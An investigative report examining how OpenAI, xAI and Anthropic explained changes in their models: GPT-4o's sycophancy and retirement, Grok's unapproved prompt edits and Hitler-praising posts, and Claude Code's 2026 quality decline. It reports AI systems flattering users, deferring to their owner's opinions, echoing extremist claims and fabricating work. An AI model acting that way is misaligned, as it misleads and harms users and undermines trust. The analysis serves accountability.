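### GPT-4o returns

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on its release in August 2025, and many users hated the change and found the new model cold. The Journal quoted one who told Altman, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours and gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

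OpenAI had just published figures showing that GPT-4o was almost three times as sycophantic as its replacement. In May, having learned that people can like a model that is bad for them, it had also written that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. The complaints in August were a good test of whether it would act on that lesson, and it gave in within a day. It could fairly answer that these users were adults who had knowingly chosen the model, whereas the April update had reached everyone by default. OpenAI (2026) later explained, without mentioning sycophancy, that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

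### Code orange and code red

In mid-October 2025, Altman said on social media that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax its restrictions. Customers would get a choice of personalities, and verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations.

The claim had some basis. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an update to GPT-5 that month, and it calculated that answers falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. But OpenAI was evaluating its own work, and the problem remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite the company's estimate that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

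Inside the company, the discussion was about growth. Four employees told the two reporters that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. (OpenAI had also declared a code orange that spring, the Journal reported, about sycophancy.)

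Altman's public reason and Turley's internal one are compatible, since Altman explained why OpenAI could now safely make ChatGPT warmer and Turley explained why it needed to. Both could have driven the change, if OpenAI would have waited without the safety work and would not have acted without the competition. But Altman's post gave only the first reason. The omission matters because a company that needs more users has a motive to decide early that a danger is under control.

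The pressure increased in November, when Google released its Gemini 3 model. On 1 December Altman sent staff a "code red" memo. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his warning that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". OpenAI postponed advertising and other projects to concentrate on the chatbot. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* reports that these projects included AI agents for health and shopping.

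The Journal reported that Altman's first priority was "better use of user signals", and that as an example he wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of the LM Arena rankings. Votes there are very short-term feedback, since a visitor just reads two replies and picks one. In April OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction instead.

In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann took the memo to mean that OpenAI would rely on user feedback instead of having professionals vet the answers. That reading probably goes too far, because OpenAI had never promised to stop using such feedback, and its spokeswoman told the Journal that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep user signals from becoming too powerful, but outsiders can't verify this.

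There is no obvious sign that the models deteriorated after the memo. In the August 2026 report, OpenAI compared six versions of ChatGPT's default models released since March. Their emotional reliance scores ranged from 96.1% to 98.9% with no clear trend, and the self-harm score rose from 81.6% for the oldest version to at least 90% for both August models. Everyday flattery could have increased without affecting either score.

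Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI could still have met its separate goal of a 5% increase in daily users.

### GPT-4o's retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models now offered the warmth and the help with creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

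The second figure, 0.1% of all users, understates the share of users who chose GPT-4o when they could. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who cared enough about the model to try to recreate it before it disappeared.

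OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits against it when it explained why it was retiring GPT-4o. By November 2025 it faced five wrongful-death suits, and families were accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety, particularly with GPT-4o. Removing the model from ChatGPT would limit further claims, and citing safety as the reason could have helped the plaintiffs. So OpenAI had a motive both to retire the model and to attribute the decision to low usage.

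The details of GPT-4o's retirement do little to show whether OpenAI wanted to simplify ChatGPT's menu or to get the model away from vulnerable users. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice, compared with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, both of which it retired later in 2026 for "limited usage". But three other models left ChatGPT with GPT-4o on the same short notice, including GPT-4.1 mini, which nobody was criticizing for acting as a friend to users, so the timing may not reflect urgency about GPT-4o in particular. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to programmers, which is consistent with either motive.

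### The adult version

Altman had promised erotic conversations for December 2025. OpenAI missed that date, and in January it briefed the council of outside well-being experts it had set up the previous autumn. It had said in October that it would consult the council about the effects of erotica. All the members objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a report in the Journal. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would get access to it. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Even so, OpenAI said in its post of 29 January that it was still making progress toward a version for adults.

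In early March, OpenAI postponed the feature again, this time to concentrate on higher priorities, according to Android Authority. Later that month, it told the Financial Times that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. It now wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from these three groups. There were also technical obstacles. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate the check would have let in about 12 million. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) adds that the company had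 trouble training its models for this use.

The need for research was a good reason to stop, but it was equally good in October, when Altman made the announcement, and in January, when the council objected, so it cannot explain why OpenAI stopped in March. The objections of investors and employees, the failures of the age check and the company's other priorities explain the timing better. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

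### What held OpenAI back

Lawsuits cannot explain all of OpenAI's caution. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, filed their wrongful-death suit in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, so OpenAI must have trained the model to flatter less before then. Embarrassment over the April update could have been a sufficient motive, and so could a sincere belief in the postmortem. These motives are hard to separate because OpenAI wrote the postmortem in response to the embarrassment.

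Legal pressure explains OpenAI's later measures at least as well as anything the company had published. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) reports that this followed criticism and legal complaints that the chatbot had driven some users to suicide. Less than two months later, Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that its guardrails did not work as promised (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

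The published reasons most visibly affected what OpenAI measures. When they conflicted with something users or executives badly wanted, they did not visibly stop it. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back despite its sycophancy score, and Altman asked for better use of user signals seven months after the company had admitted misreading them. The adult version did halt over worries about emotional dependence, which OpenAI had itself raised in May 2025. But the people who voiced those worries were advisers, employees and investors, and none of the reports suggests that anyone held the company to its earlier statements.

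OpenAI's withdrawal of the o4-mini update in June 2025 is the best counterevidence. The company credited its own monitoring, not complaints or a court case, and acted within a week. But the decision was easy, since the update was only meant to improve the length of a small model's answers.

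## xAI's explanations of Grok's political behavior, 2025

OpenAI never denied that it chose to release its flattering model, and the dispute was about its reasons. But when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused three political scandals in 2025, xAI said each time that Grok's instructions had changed without the company's approval. If so, the company had no reason for the changes that could be tested, so the first step is to check whether anyone in charge approved them.

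### Two changes that nobody approved

In February, users who looked at Grok's system prompt, which xAI did not hide, found a line instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that Musk "was not involved at any point". He promised no reforms, and in his view the system was working because users could read the prompt and object.

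xAI's explanation is believable. A week earlier, users had shared screenshots in which Grok said that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it. An employee who had just seen this could easily think that shielding the two men from criticism was part of the job. But the employee's time at OpenAI does not explain why one person could rewrite the instructions for every user.

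The second scandal took place on X, the social network xAI had by then acquired, where anyone can tag @grok and get a public reply. On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted an explanation.

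VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the post. xAI wrote that at about 3:15 in the morning "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt of the bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its "core values". It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that keeps a dated record of each change, so that the public could review "every prompt change". It also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team to respond to bad answers around the clock.

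xAI did not identify who made the change. The rogue employee who appears in later reports, such as the one in Newsday (2025), seems to be an inference from the second promise, which mentions employees. Grok also blamed "some rogue employee" when users asked, but a chatbot has no way of knowing who edited its prompt.

Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* recounts that many people suspected Musk because the change was made at 3:15 a.m. The hour is poor evidence, since any engineer can be awake then. The subject is better evidence, because Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, and the Trump administration had resettled a group of white South Africans in the United States only days before. xAI also did not repeat Babuschkin's assurance that Musk was not involved. When a Rolling Stone writer put the theory to Grok, it answered that the "big boss" wouldn't need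 to sneak around. This argument is fair regardless of its source, but it assumes that "unauthorized" meant against the owner's wishes. xAI's complaint was that someone had skipped the review, which an owner can do as easily as an employee, and probably more easily.

xAI said it had conducted "a thorough investigation", so it presumably knew whose account had made the edit. It may have had good reasons to protect an employee's name. It had less reason to withhold the wording of the instruction, which would have let outsiders check whether it could have produced what they saw. They had a particular use for it, because on 15 May, the day after the change, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Four days later xAI had still not clarified whether the same edit was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).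 An instruction about South Africa would not obviously have that effect.

### The old instructions that came back in July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". By 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off that afternoon. Late on 11 July, it apologized for the "horrific behavior" and published its most detailed explanation of the year.

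Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated "an upstream code path", which is software that handles a post before it reaches the model. The update accidentally added a set of retired instructions to Grok's prompt. To find out which instructions caused the behavior, xAI ran ablations, which involve removing one part of a system at a time and checking whether the fault goes away.

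A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, has a copy of xAI's whole thread, which lists eleven revived instructions. xAI blamed three of them: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI wrote that these lines led Grok to join in when a thread already contained hate speech. It blamed no individual this time. It said it had deleted the instructions and added tests and monitoring, and it promised to publish Grok's new prompt on GitHub.

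This explanation is much better than the one in May because anyone with access to the system could test it by restoring the three lines. Even without access, outsiders could check xAI's claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" and had affected no other service. Two days before xAI's explanation appeared, the blogger thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No* that by all reports only the public bot had gone wrong, not the Grok that people used in private chats. If both ran on the same model, a fault in it would probably have shown up in both.

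Simon Willison also checked xAI's account against the prompts the company had published on GitHub. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he reports that the line about offending the politically correct appears nowhere in their history. This does not show that xAI made the line up, because its account can explain the absence. The instructions would be missing if xAI had retired them before it began publishing prompts in May and other software had then added them to the prompt in July without changing the published file.

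The finding casts more doubt on xAI's promise than on its explanation. In May, xAI said the public could review every change to Grok's prompt. Less than two months later, by xAI's own account, Grok ran for 16 hours on instructions missing from the public record. Willison pointed out that xAI was updating the record by hand and recommended a system that would publish each prompt automatically when it went into use.

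The 16 hours also reflect badly on the round-the-clock monitoring team, which was meant to let xAI "respond faster" if everything else failed. xAI said it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July but did not disable the bot until 3:13 p.m. The team may still have existed and done its best.

xAI's account has a bigger problem with dates. On Saturday 5 July, two days before the update that xAI blamed, Grok told an X user that Hollywood was full of "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". Asked which group was responsible, it pointed to "Jewish executives". Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) dates the exchange, and Ha (2025), in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, had already reported it by Sunday. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had called claims of Jewish control of the media antisemitic. So something had changed before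 7 July, and the obvious candidate is whatever Musk was announcing on the 4th. One user who saw Grok's new partisan answers that weekend remarked that the published prompts hadn't changed, which suggests that xAI had altered the model's training or the way the bot picked its sources.

xAI titled its thread as an account of what happened on 8 July, and as an account of that day it may well be right. OpenAI's postmortem had a similar limit, since it left the flattery of the March version of GPT-4o unexplained. In both cases the company explained the last step of a longer change and left out the earlier step, which it had taken on purpose.

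Over the same holiday weekend, xAI also added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The instruction was in force when the Hitler posts appeared. xAI did not list it among the causes, but removed it after the scandal and restored it on 15 July. xAI may have restored it because tests showed it was harmless, or because the company's owner liked it. Outsiders can't tell which, because xAI did not publish the results of the ablations.

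### Whether Musk contradicted xAI

Another way to test an explanation is to compare what different people at the company say about the same event. Musk had blamed Grok's foundation model, the large trained model on which xAI builds its products, while xAI said in July that the model had nothing to do with that month's scandal. The two statements concern different faults, so they don't contradict each other, although they appear to. Ha reports that Musk promised to retrain Grok because xAI had trained it on "far too much garbage". He said so before the July scandal, when he was also asking X users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect", so he was unlikely to be complaining that Grok was too favorable to Hitler.

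Musk's explanation of Grok's posts praising Hitler matches xAI's. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* quotes him blaming "a system prompt regression", meaning an accidental return to an earlier and worse prompt. He wrote this before xAI published its findings, but the two accounts are not independent, since he would have heard from the engineers.

xAI itself promised "a fix to the underlying model" on 13 July, but that was for a third fault. Grok 4, a new model that the company released that week, had been searching X for Musk's own opinions before it answered questions on subjects such as abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Nothing in the prompt told it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives xAI's explanation. When users asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that it ought to agree with the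 company that made it, and went to look up what that company or its owner had said.

Other statements fit less well. During the scandal, the Grok account on X posted that xAI could "update the model where training could be improved", which points to the model rather than the prompt. Whoever wrote this may have used a stock phrase without yet knowing the cause, much as the OpenAI employee blamed the wrong line of a prompt in April. Musk also said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which puts part of the blame on users. Users did provoke some of the posts, including one who asked which "20th century historical figure" could best deal with people who appeared to be celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. But Engadget reports that in some cases Grok made Nazi references without any prompting.

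xAI's word "independent" also claims too much. Its ablations could show that the bad answers stopped when the three lines were gone, and so that the lines were necessary. They could not show that the lines would have been enough with a different model underneath. thezvi was "very confident" that the milder published line about political incorrectness would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also changed Grok's training. If he is right, the prompt set off the behavior and the training made it possible. xAI would then be correct about what changed on 7 July and wrong to rule out the model.

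### Replaying the published prompts

The New York Times used xAI's published prompts to test how they affected Grok's answers, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok's API, a connection for software, lets programmers supply their own system prompt. The reporters took 41 questions from a political survey by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok with the prompt xAI had published in May, then with each later version. If the model stays the same and only the prompt varies, any consistent change in the answers must come from the prompt.

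One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May, but under the prompt of 6 July it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Under the prompt of 11 July, more than half of the 41 answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. According to FlowingData, about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, so at most about six had not moved.

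heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts pushed Grok's answers sharply to the left, and that the company reversed this within days. The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

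The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison with the business version supports the claim that the slant came from the prompts, which xAI wrote and chose deliberately. But this doesn't show that xAI intended every effect. A company trying to move Grok to the right on everything would not have wanted a third of the answers to move left, and the Times read those answers as a sign of how little control Musk had.

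The method depends on the published prompts being the ones Grok used, but in July the published record omitted the revived instructions. Replaying the 8 July prompt therefore cannot reproduce the bot that praised Hitler. It would also miss the 4 July change if xAI made that change in training or in the choice of sources. The public bot read the posts around a question before replying, but survey questions sent through an API don't include that context. The reporters also tested old prompts on the model available when they ran their tests, which may have differed from the one in use in May.

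Despite these gaps, the replay is good evidence of how each published prompt affects Grok's answers, because that depends on comparing one prompt with the next, not on having a complete record. The gaps do make the replay an unreliable record of what people on X read on a particular day. That matters less for judging xAI's reasons, since the published prompts are the changes the company made openly.

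### Neutrality and Musk's complaints

According to xAI, Grok aims at "political neutrality" and at being "maximally truth-seeking". Musk's posts on X make it possible to compare this aim with what happened after he disliked an answer. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 8 July, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported, Grok's published instructions told it to assume that some of what the media reported was biased, and the Times found that it now named the left as the more violent side. (The new answer counts incidents while the old one was about deaths, so strictly speaking both could be true.)

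A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, a well-known concern of Musk's.

Musk's displeasure passes the test for an operative reason about as clearly as any reason can when judged from outside the company. xAI very likely would not have revised Grok's answer about the greatest threat to civilization overnight if he had not objected. Musk publicly said what he wanted and set a deadline, whereas outsiders usually have to guess at an executive's wishes.

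Musk may still be sincere about neutrality. He may believe that Grok learned a left-wing slant from its training data and that each of his corrections brings it closer to the truth. Many researchers have found that language models lean left, which gives the first belief some support. But someone who wanted neutrality would expect to find mistakes on both sides, including some that favored his own opinions. Nobody can settle by reasoning whether low fertility or misinformation is the greater threat, and a neutral chatbot would presumably say so instead of swapping one answer for the other.

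xAI did make some changes that went against Musk's views or interests. It removed the February line that protected him and, in July, it told Grok not to base its answers on his stated beliefs, because consulting them was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The update that moved Grok's answers to the left after the Hitler posts belongs on this list as well. All three followed public embarrassment, whereas the changes in the other direction needed only a post from Musk.

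The three unapproved changes, like the approved ones, favored Musk's interests or views. The February line protected Musk and Trump, the May edit took up a cause that Musk had promoted, and the instructions that came back in July told Grok to offend the politically correct. Carelessness alone would be expected to produce some changes that went against his views. Critics conclude that Musk ordered the changes, but no evidence of an order has come out, and he had nothing to gain from a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler. Another possible explanation is that people at xAI knew what he liked and wrote instructions to match, sometimes without asking. This would fit Babuschkin's description of an employee who thought the change would help. If staff were guessing at what Musk would have authorized, xAI could sincerely and truthfully call the changes "unauthorized" and still mislead the public.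 However, three cases are not many, and an unapproved change that annoyed Musk might never have made the news.

xAI's revisions after the July apology support this reading to some extent. One of the eleven instructions it deleted told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The new prompt of 11 July told it to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and to trust its own "knowledge and values", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. xAI had never blamed that instruction, so it did not contradict itself by bringing it back. But the distrust of the press was evidently policy, and only the manners were an accident.

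### What became of the published prompts

Outsiders could make most of these checks only because xAI published its prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers and found that only xAI and Anthropic disclosed the system prompts of their main products. The prompts xAI published covered Grok on its own website and on X, and included some text that xAI adds when programmers use the API. OpenAI and Google published nothing comparable, so nobody could have run the Times's test on ChatGPT or Gemini.

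In the best case, the public record of Grok's prompts worked as xAI had promised, and anyone could compare the company's account of a change with the edit itself. On 15 July 2025, xAI announced that it had adjusted Grok 4's prompt to stop the model from looking up Musk's opinions. Willison (2025) found the matching change on GitHub, including a new sentence that told Grok to answer from "independent analysis". A second change addressed Grok's answers about its surname. Grok 4 has no surname, and when users asked for one, it had searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's events, and answered "MechaHitler".

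When xAI made its promise in May 2025, Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda and online manipulation, wrote in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that publication could be a good thing, but that it might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

xAI updated its public collection of prompts for about six months. The company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on GitHub, still had the collection online in September 2026 but had last updated it on 18 November 2025. It was still using GitHub, where it updated three other projects on 10 September 2026. It had also kept changing Grok. A list of announcements on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page includes Grok 4.5 and, on 12 August 2026, Grok 4.6. The company could in theory have released these models without changing their prompts, but no developer works that way, and xAI had sometimes rewritten Grok's instructions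 twice in one week.

xAI may have stopped updating its published prompts for reasons other than embarrassment. The Times's findings were public by October 2025, and xAI updated the prompts once more after that. A record maintained by hand can also lapse because the person responsible leaves or gets busy, a weakness Willison had noticed in July. xAI had invited the public to comment on every change, and by September 2026 the collection had 66 open user reports and 27 proposed edits waiting for an answer.

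## Anthropic's explanation of why Claude Code got worse, spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software. A developer gives it a task, and the model reads and edits files and runs commands, sometimes for half an hour without help. In March and April 2026 many users complained that it had become careless and forgetful, and some suspected Anthropic of making it worse to save computing power. Anthropic eventually agreed that the tool had got worse but gave other causes. xAI had said that nobody approved the changes that embarrassed it, but Anthropic had made most of its changes on purpose, so outsiders could examine its decisions.

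### The denial of September 2025

Anthropic faced the same suspicion the year before, when Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and early September. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's statement of 9 September that it never intentionally degrades model quality "as a result of demand or other factors". According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company didn't announce that it had found the causes until three days later. Denying intent before announcing the causes isn't suspicious, since managers can know that they didn't order a cut in quality without knowing which bug is to blame.

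The full postmortem followed on 17 September. In a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), the company wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and blamed "infrastructure bugs alone". The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. InfoQ (2025) reports that observers pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware.

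On this account nobody had decided to make Claude worse, so there was no decision for Anthropic to justify. In 2026 there were several.

### Laurenzo's analysis

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, posted the most detailed complaint on GitHub on 2 April 2026. It covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of "thinking", the text in which the model reasons before it acts. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the same text, and its poster describes the data as his own and says that Claude wrote the report. The figures therefore probably describe one very heavy user, not a sample of customers.

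Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited until 12 February, and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. By late March, the user was interrupting it about twelve times as often.

Thinking was harder to measure, because Claude Code stopped showing it. In these logs, it went from fully visible on 4 March to fully hidden by 12 March. But each block came with a "signature", a code whose length had correlated with the length of the visible text (0.971 over 7,146 blocks). Laurenzo therefore used signatures to estimate the length of the rest. The typical block's estimated length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. She inferred that Claude was reasoning less, that this had caused the careless work, and that hiding the thinking had kept users from noticing.

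The change in Claude's behavior is large, but the user's own work changed at the same time. He went from running one to three sessions at once in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects, and his requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Judging by the percentages, the good period contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the 16 days from 8 March. A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. This is one of the most striking figures, but it is circular, because the script's author wrote it in response to that behavior and it probably didn't exist earlier.

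The weakest part of Laurenzo's report concerns the time of day. Many users believed that Claude thought less when Anthropic's servers were busy. Laurenzo's data showed the opposite, since after 8 March the estimated thinking was 18% shorter outside US working hours than during them. The report nevertheless described the reasoning as "load-sensitive", because the best hour of the day now had 8.8 times as much estimated thinking as the worst, up from 2.6 times. But the best hour was 1 a.m., which had only 13 thinking blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50, the ratio goes back to 2.6.

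Some of the other evidence was weaker. VentureBeat (2026) describes a viral post claiming that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, had fallen from 83% to 68% on a test called BridgeBench. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks included in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%.

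### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered Laurenzo within days and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He said that hiding the thinking changes only the display and "does not impact thinking itself". Claude became faster, he said, because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries of the thinking. Anyone who analyzed the stored logs would no longer find the thinking there, although it had taken place.

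This is a weaker answer than it seems, because Laurenzo relied on the signatures and did not treat missing text as missing thought. The steepest fall also came in February, when all the thinking was still visible. But Cherny's mention of summaries raises a different doubt about her method. If the visible text was only a summary, she had matched the signatures to the length of summaries, which may not vary with the length of the reasoning.

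For the fall in February, Cherny pointed to "adaptive thinking", which Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and which lets the model decide how long to think. In early March the company had also lowered Claude Code's default "effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium. He called the new level "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve" for most users. (Latency is the time a user waits for an answer.)

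Later in the same discussion, a user sent Cherny the records of five bad sessions, all run at high effort. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be "under-allocating reasoning" on some turns, and that Claude had made things up on turns where it had not reasoned at all. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the records tried it and soon reported results similar to before.

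### Three changes

On 23 April the company published a postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. In its explanation, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

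The second was a bug. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of each conversation, called a cache, so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text at every message. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity, which makes the next message slow and expensive. On 26 March Anthropic began removing Claude's older thinking from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that there would be less to process when the user came back. The program should have done this once, but it did it at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude carried on "increasingly without memory" of its reasons for what it was doing. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 of them open, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

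The third change came on 16 April with Opus 4.7, a new and wordier model. Anthropic told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, much as xAI had done with Grok, and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. Anthropic didn't name the test or say how many others showed no drop. The limit can't explain anything users noticed in March, because it wasn't introduced until April.

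### What Anthropic confirmed, rejected and left out

The postmortem confirmed the users' main complaint that Claude Code had become worse. It was thinking less by default and forgetting its own reasoning. Anthropic also believed the bug explained why some people used up their allowances so quickly, because removing the thinking at each turn made the stored copy useless. Anthropic denied deliberately degrading the models, and said that neither the API nor the systems that run the models had been affected.

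Anthropic's three causes don't include adaptive thinking, although Cherny had named it to Laurenzo and then found signs that it wasn't working properly. In Laurenzo's logs, files read per edit had fallen from 6.3 to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. One user's logs can't establish that Claude got worse for everyone in February. But if it did, Anthropic explained only the later part of the decline, as OpenAI and xAI had done in 2025 with declines in their own models.

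The postmortem is also wrong, or at least incomplete, about when one of the problems ended. Anthropic wrote that it reversed the effort change on 7 April. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that on that day it restored high effort for business customers and people who pay by usage. The entry does not list subscribers to Pro and Max, the plans for individuals. They got high effort about two weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). A copy of the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, places the change in the version after the one that had supposedly resolved all three issues.

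Cherny had defended Anthropic's openness by saying that it disclosed the effort change in the changelog and in a message inside the program. That was true, although Anthropic mentioned only Max and Team subscribers in the changelog. But the changelog has no entry from the time for the removal of old thinking, the bug fix or the word limit, which the company did not announce until the postmortem. Anthropic added the hiding of thinking summaries to the changelog on 1 April, 20 days after the thinking disappeared from Laurenzo's logs.

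Anthropic has since become more open about such changes. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026) counts eight fixes in one September release for faults that discarded stored conversations or thinking. These faults also make it easier to believe that the March bug was an accident. Anthropic (2026) warned in its release notes for 4 November that Claude's earlier thinking "can now be dropped" when users resume certain older conversations.

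### Speed, cost and whose cost

Anthropic gave slightly different reasons for lowering the effort in different statements. Cherny cited latency and cost in his reply to Laurenzo. On X, he said that users had complained about how many tokens (the small pieces of text in which Anthropic measures usage) Claude consumed. The only reason in the postmortem's opening summary is latency.

This is poor evidence of concealment. The first announcement, on 4 March, had described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", so the concern with speed predates the scandal. Later in the postmortem, Anthropic also mentions token use and says that medium effort made users' allowances last longer. Cherny was answering an engineer who had asked about tokens, and a summary necessarily omits some details.

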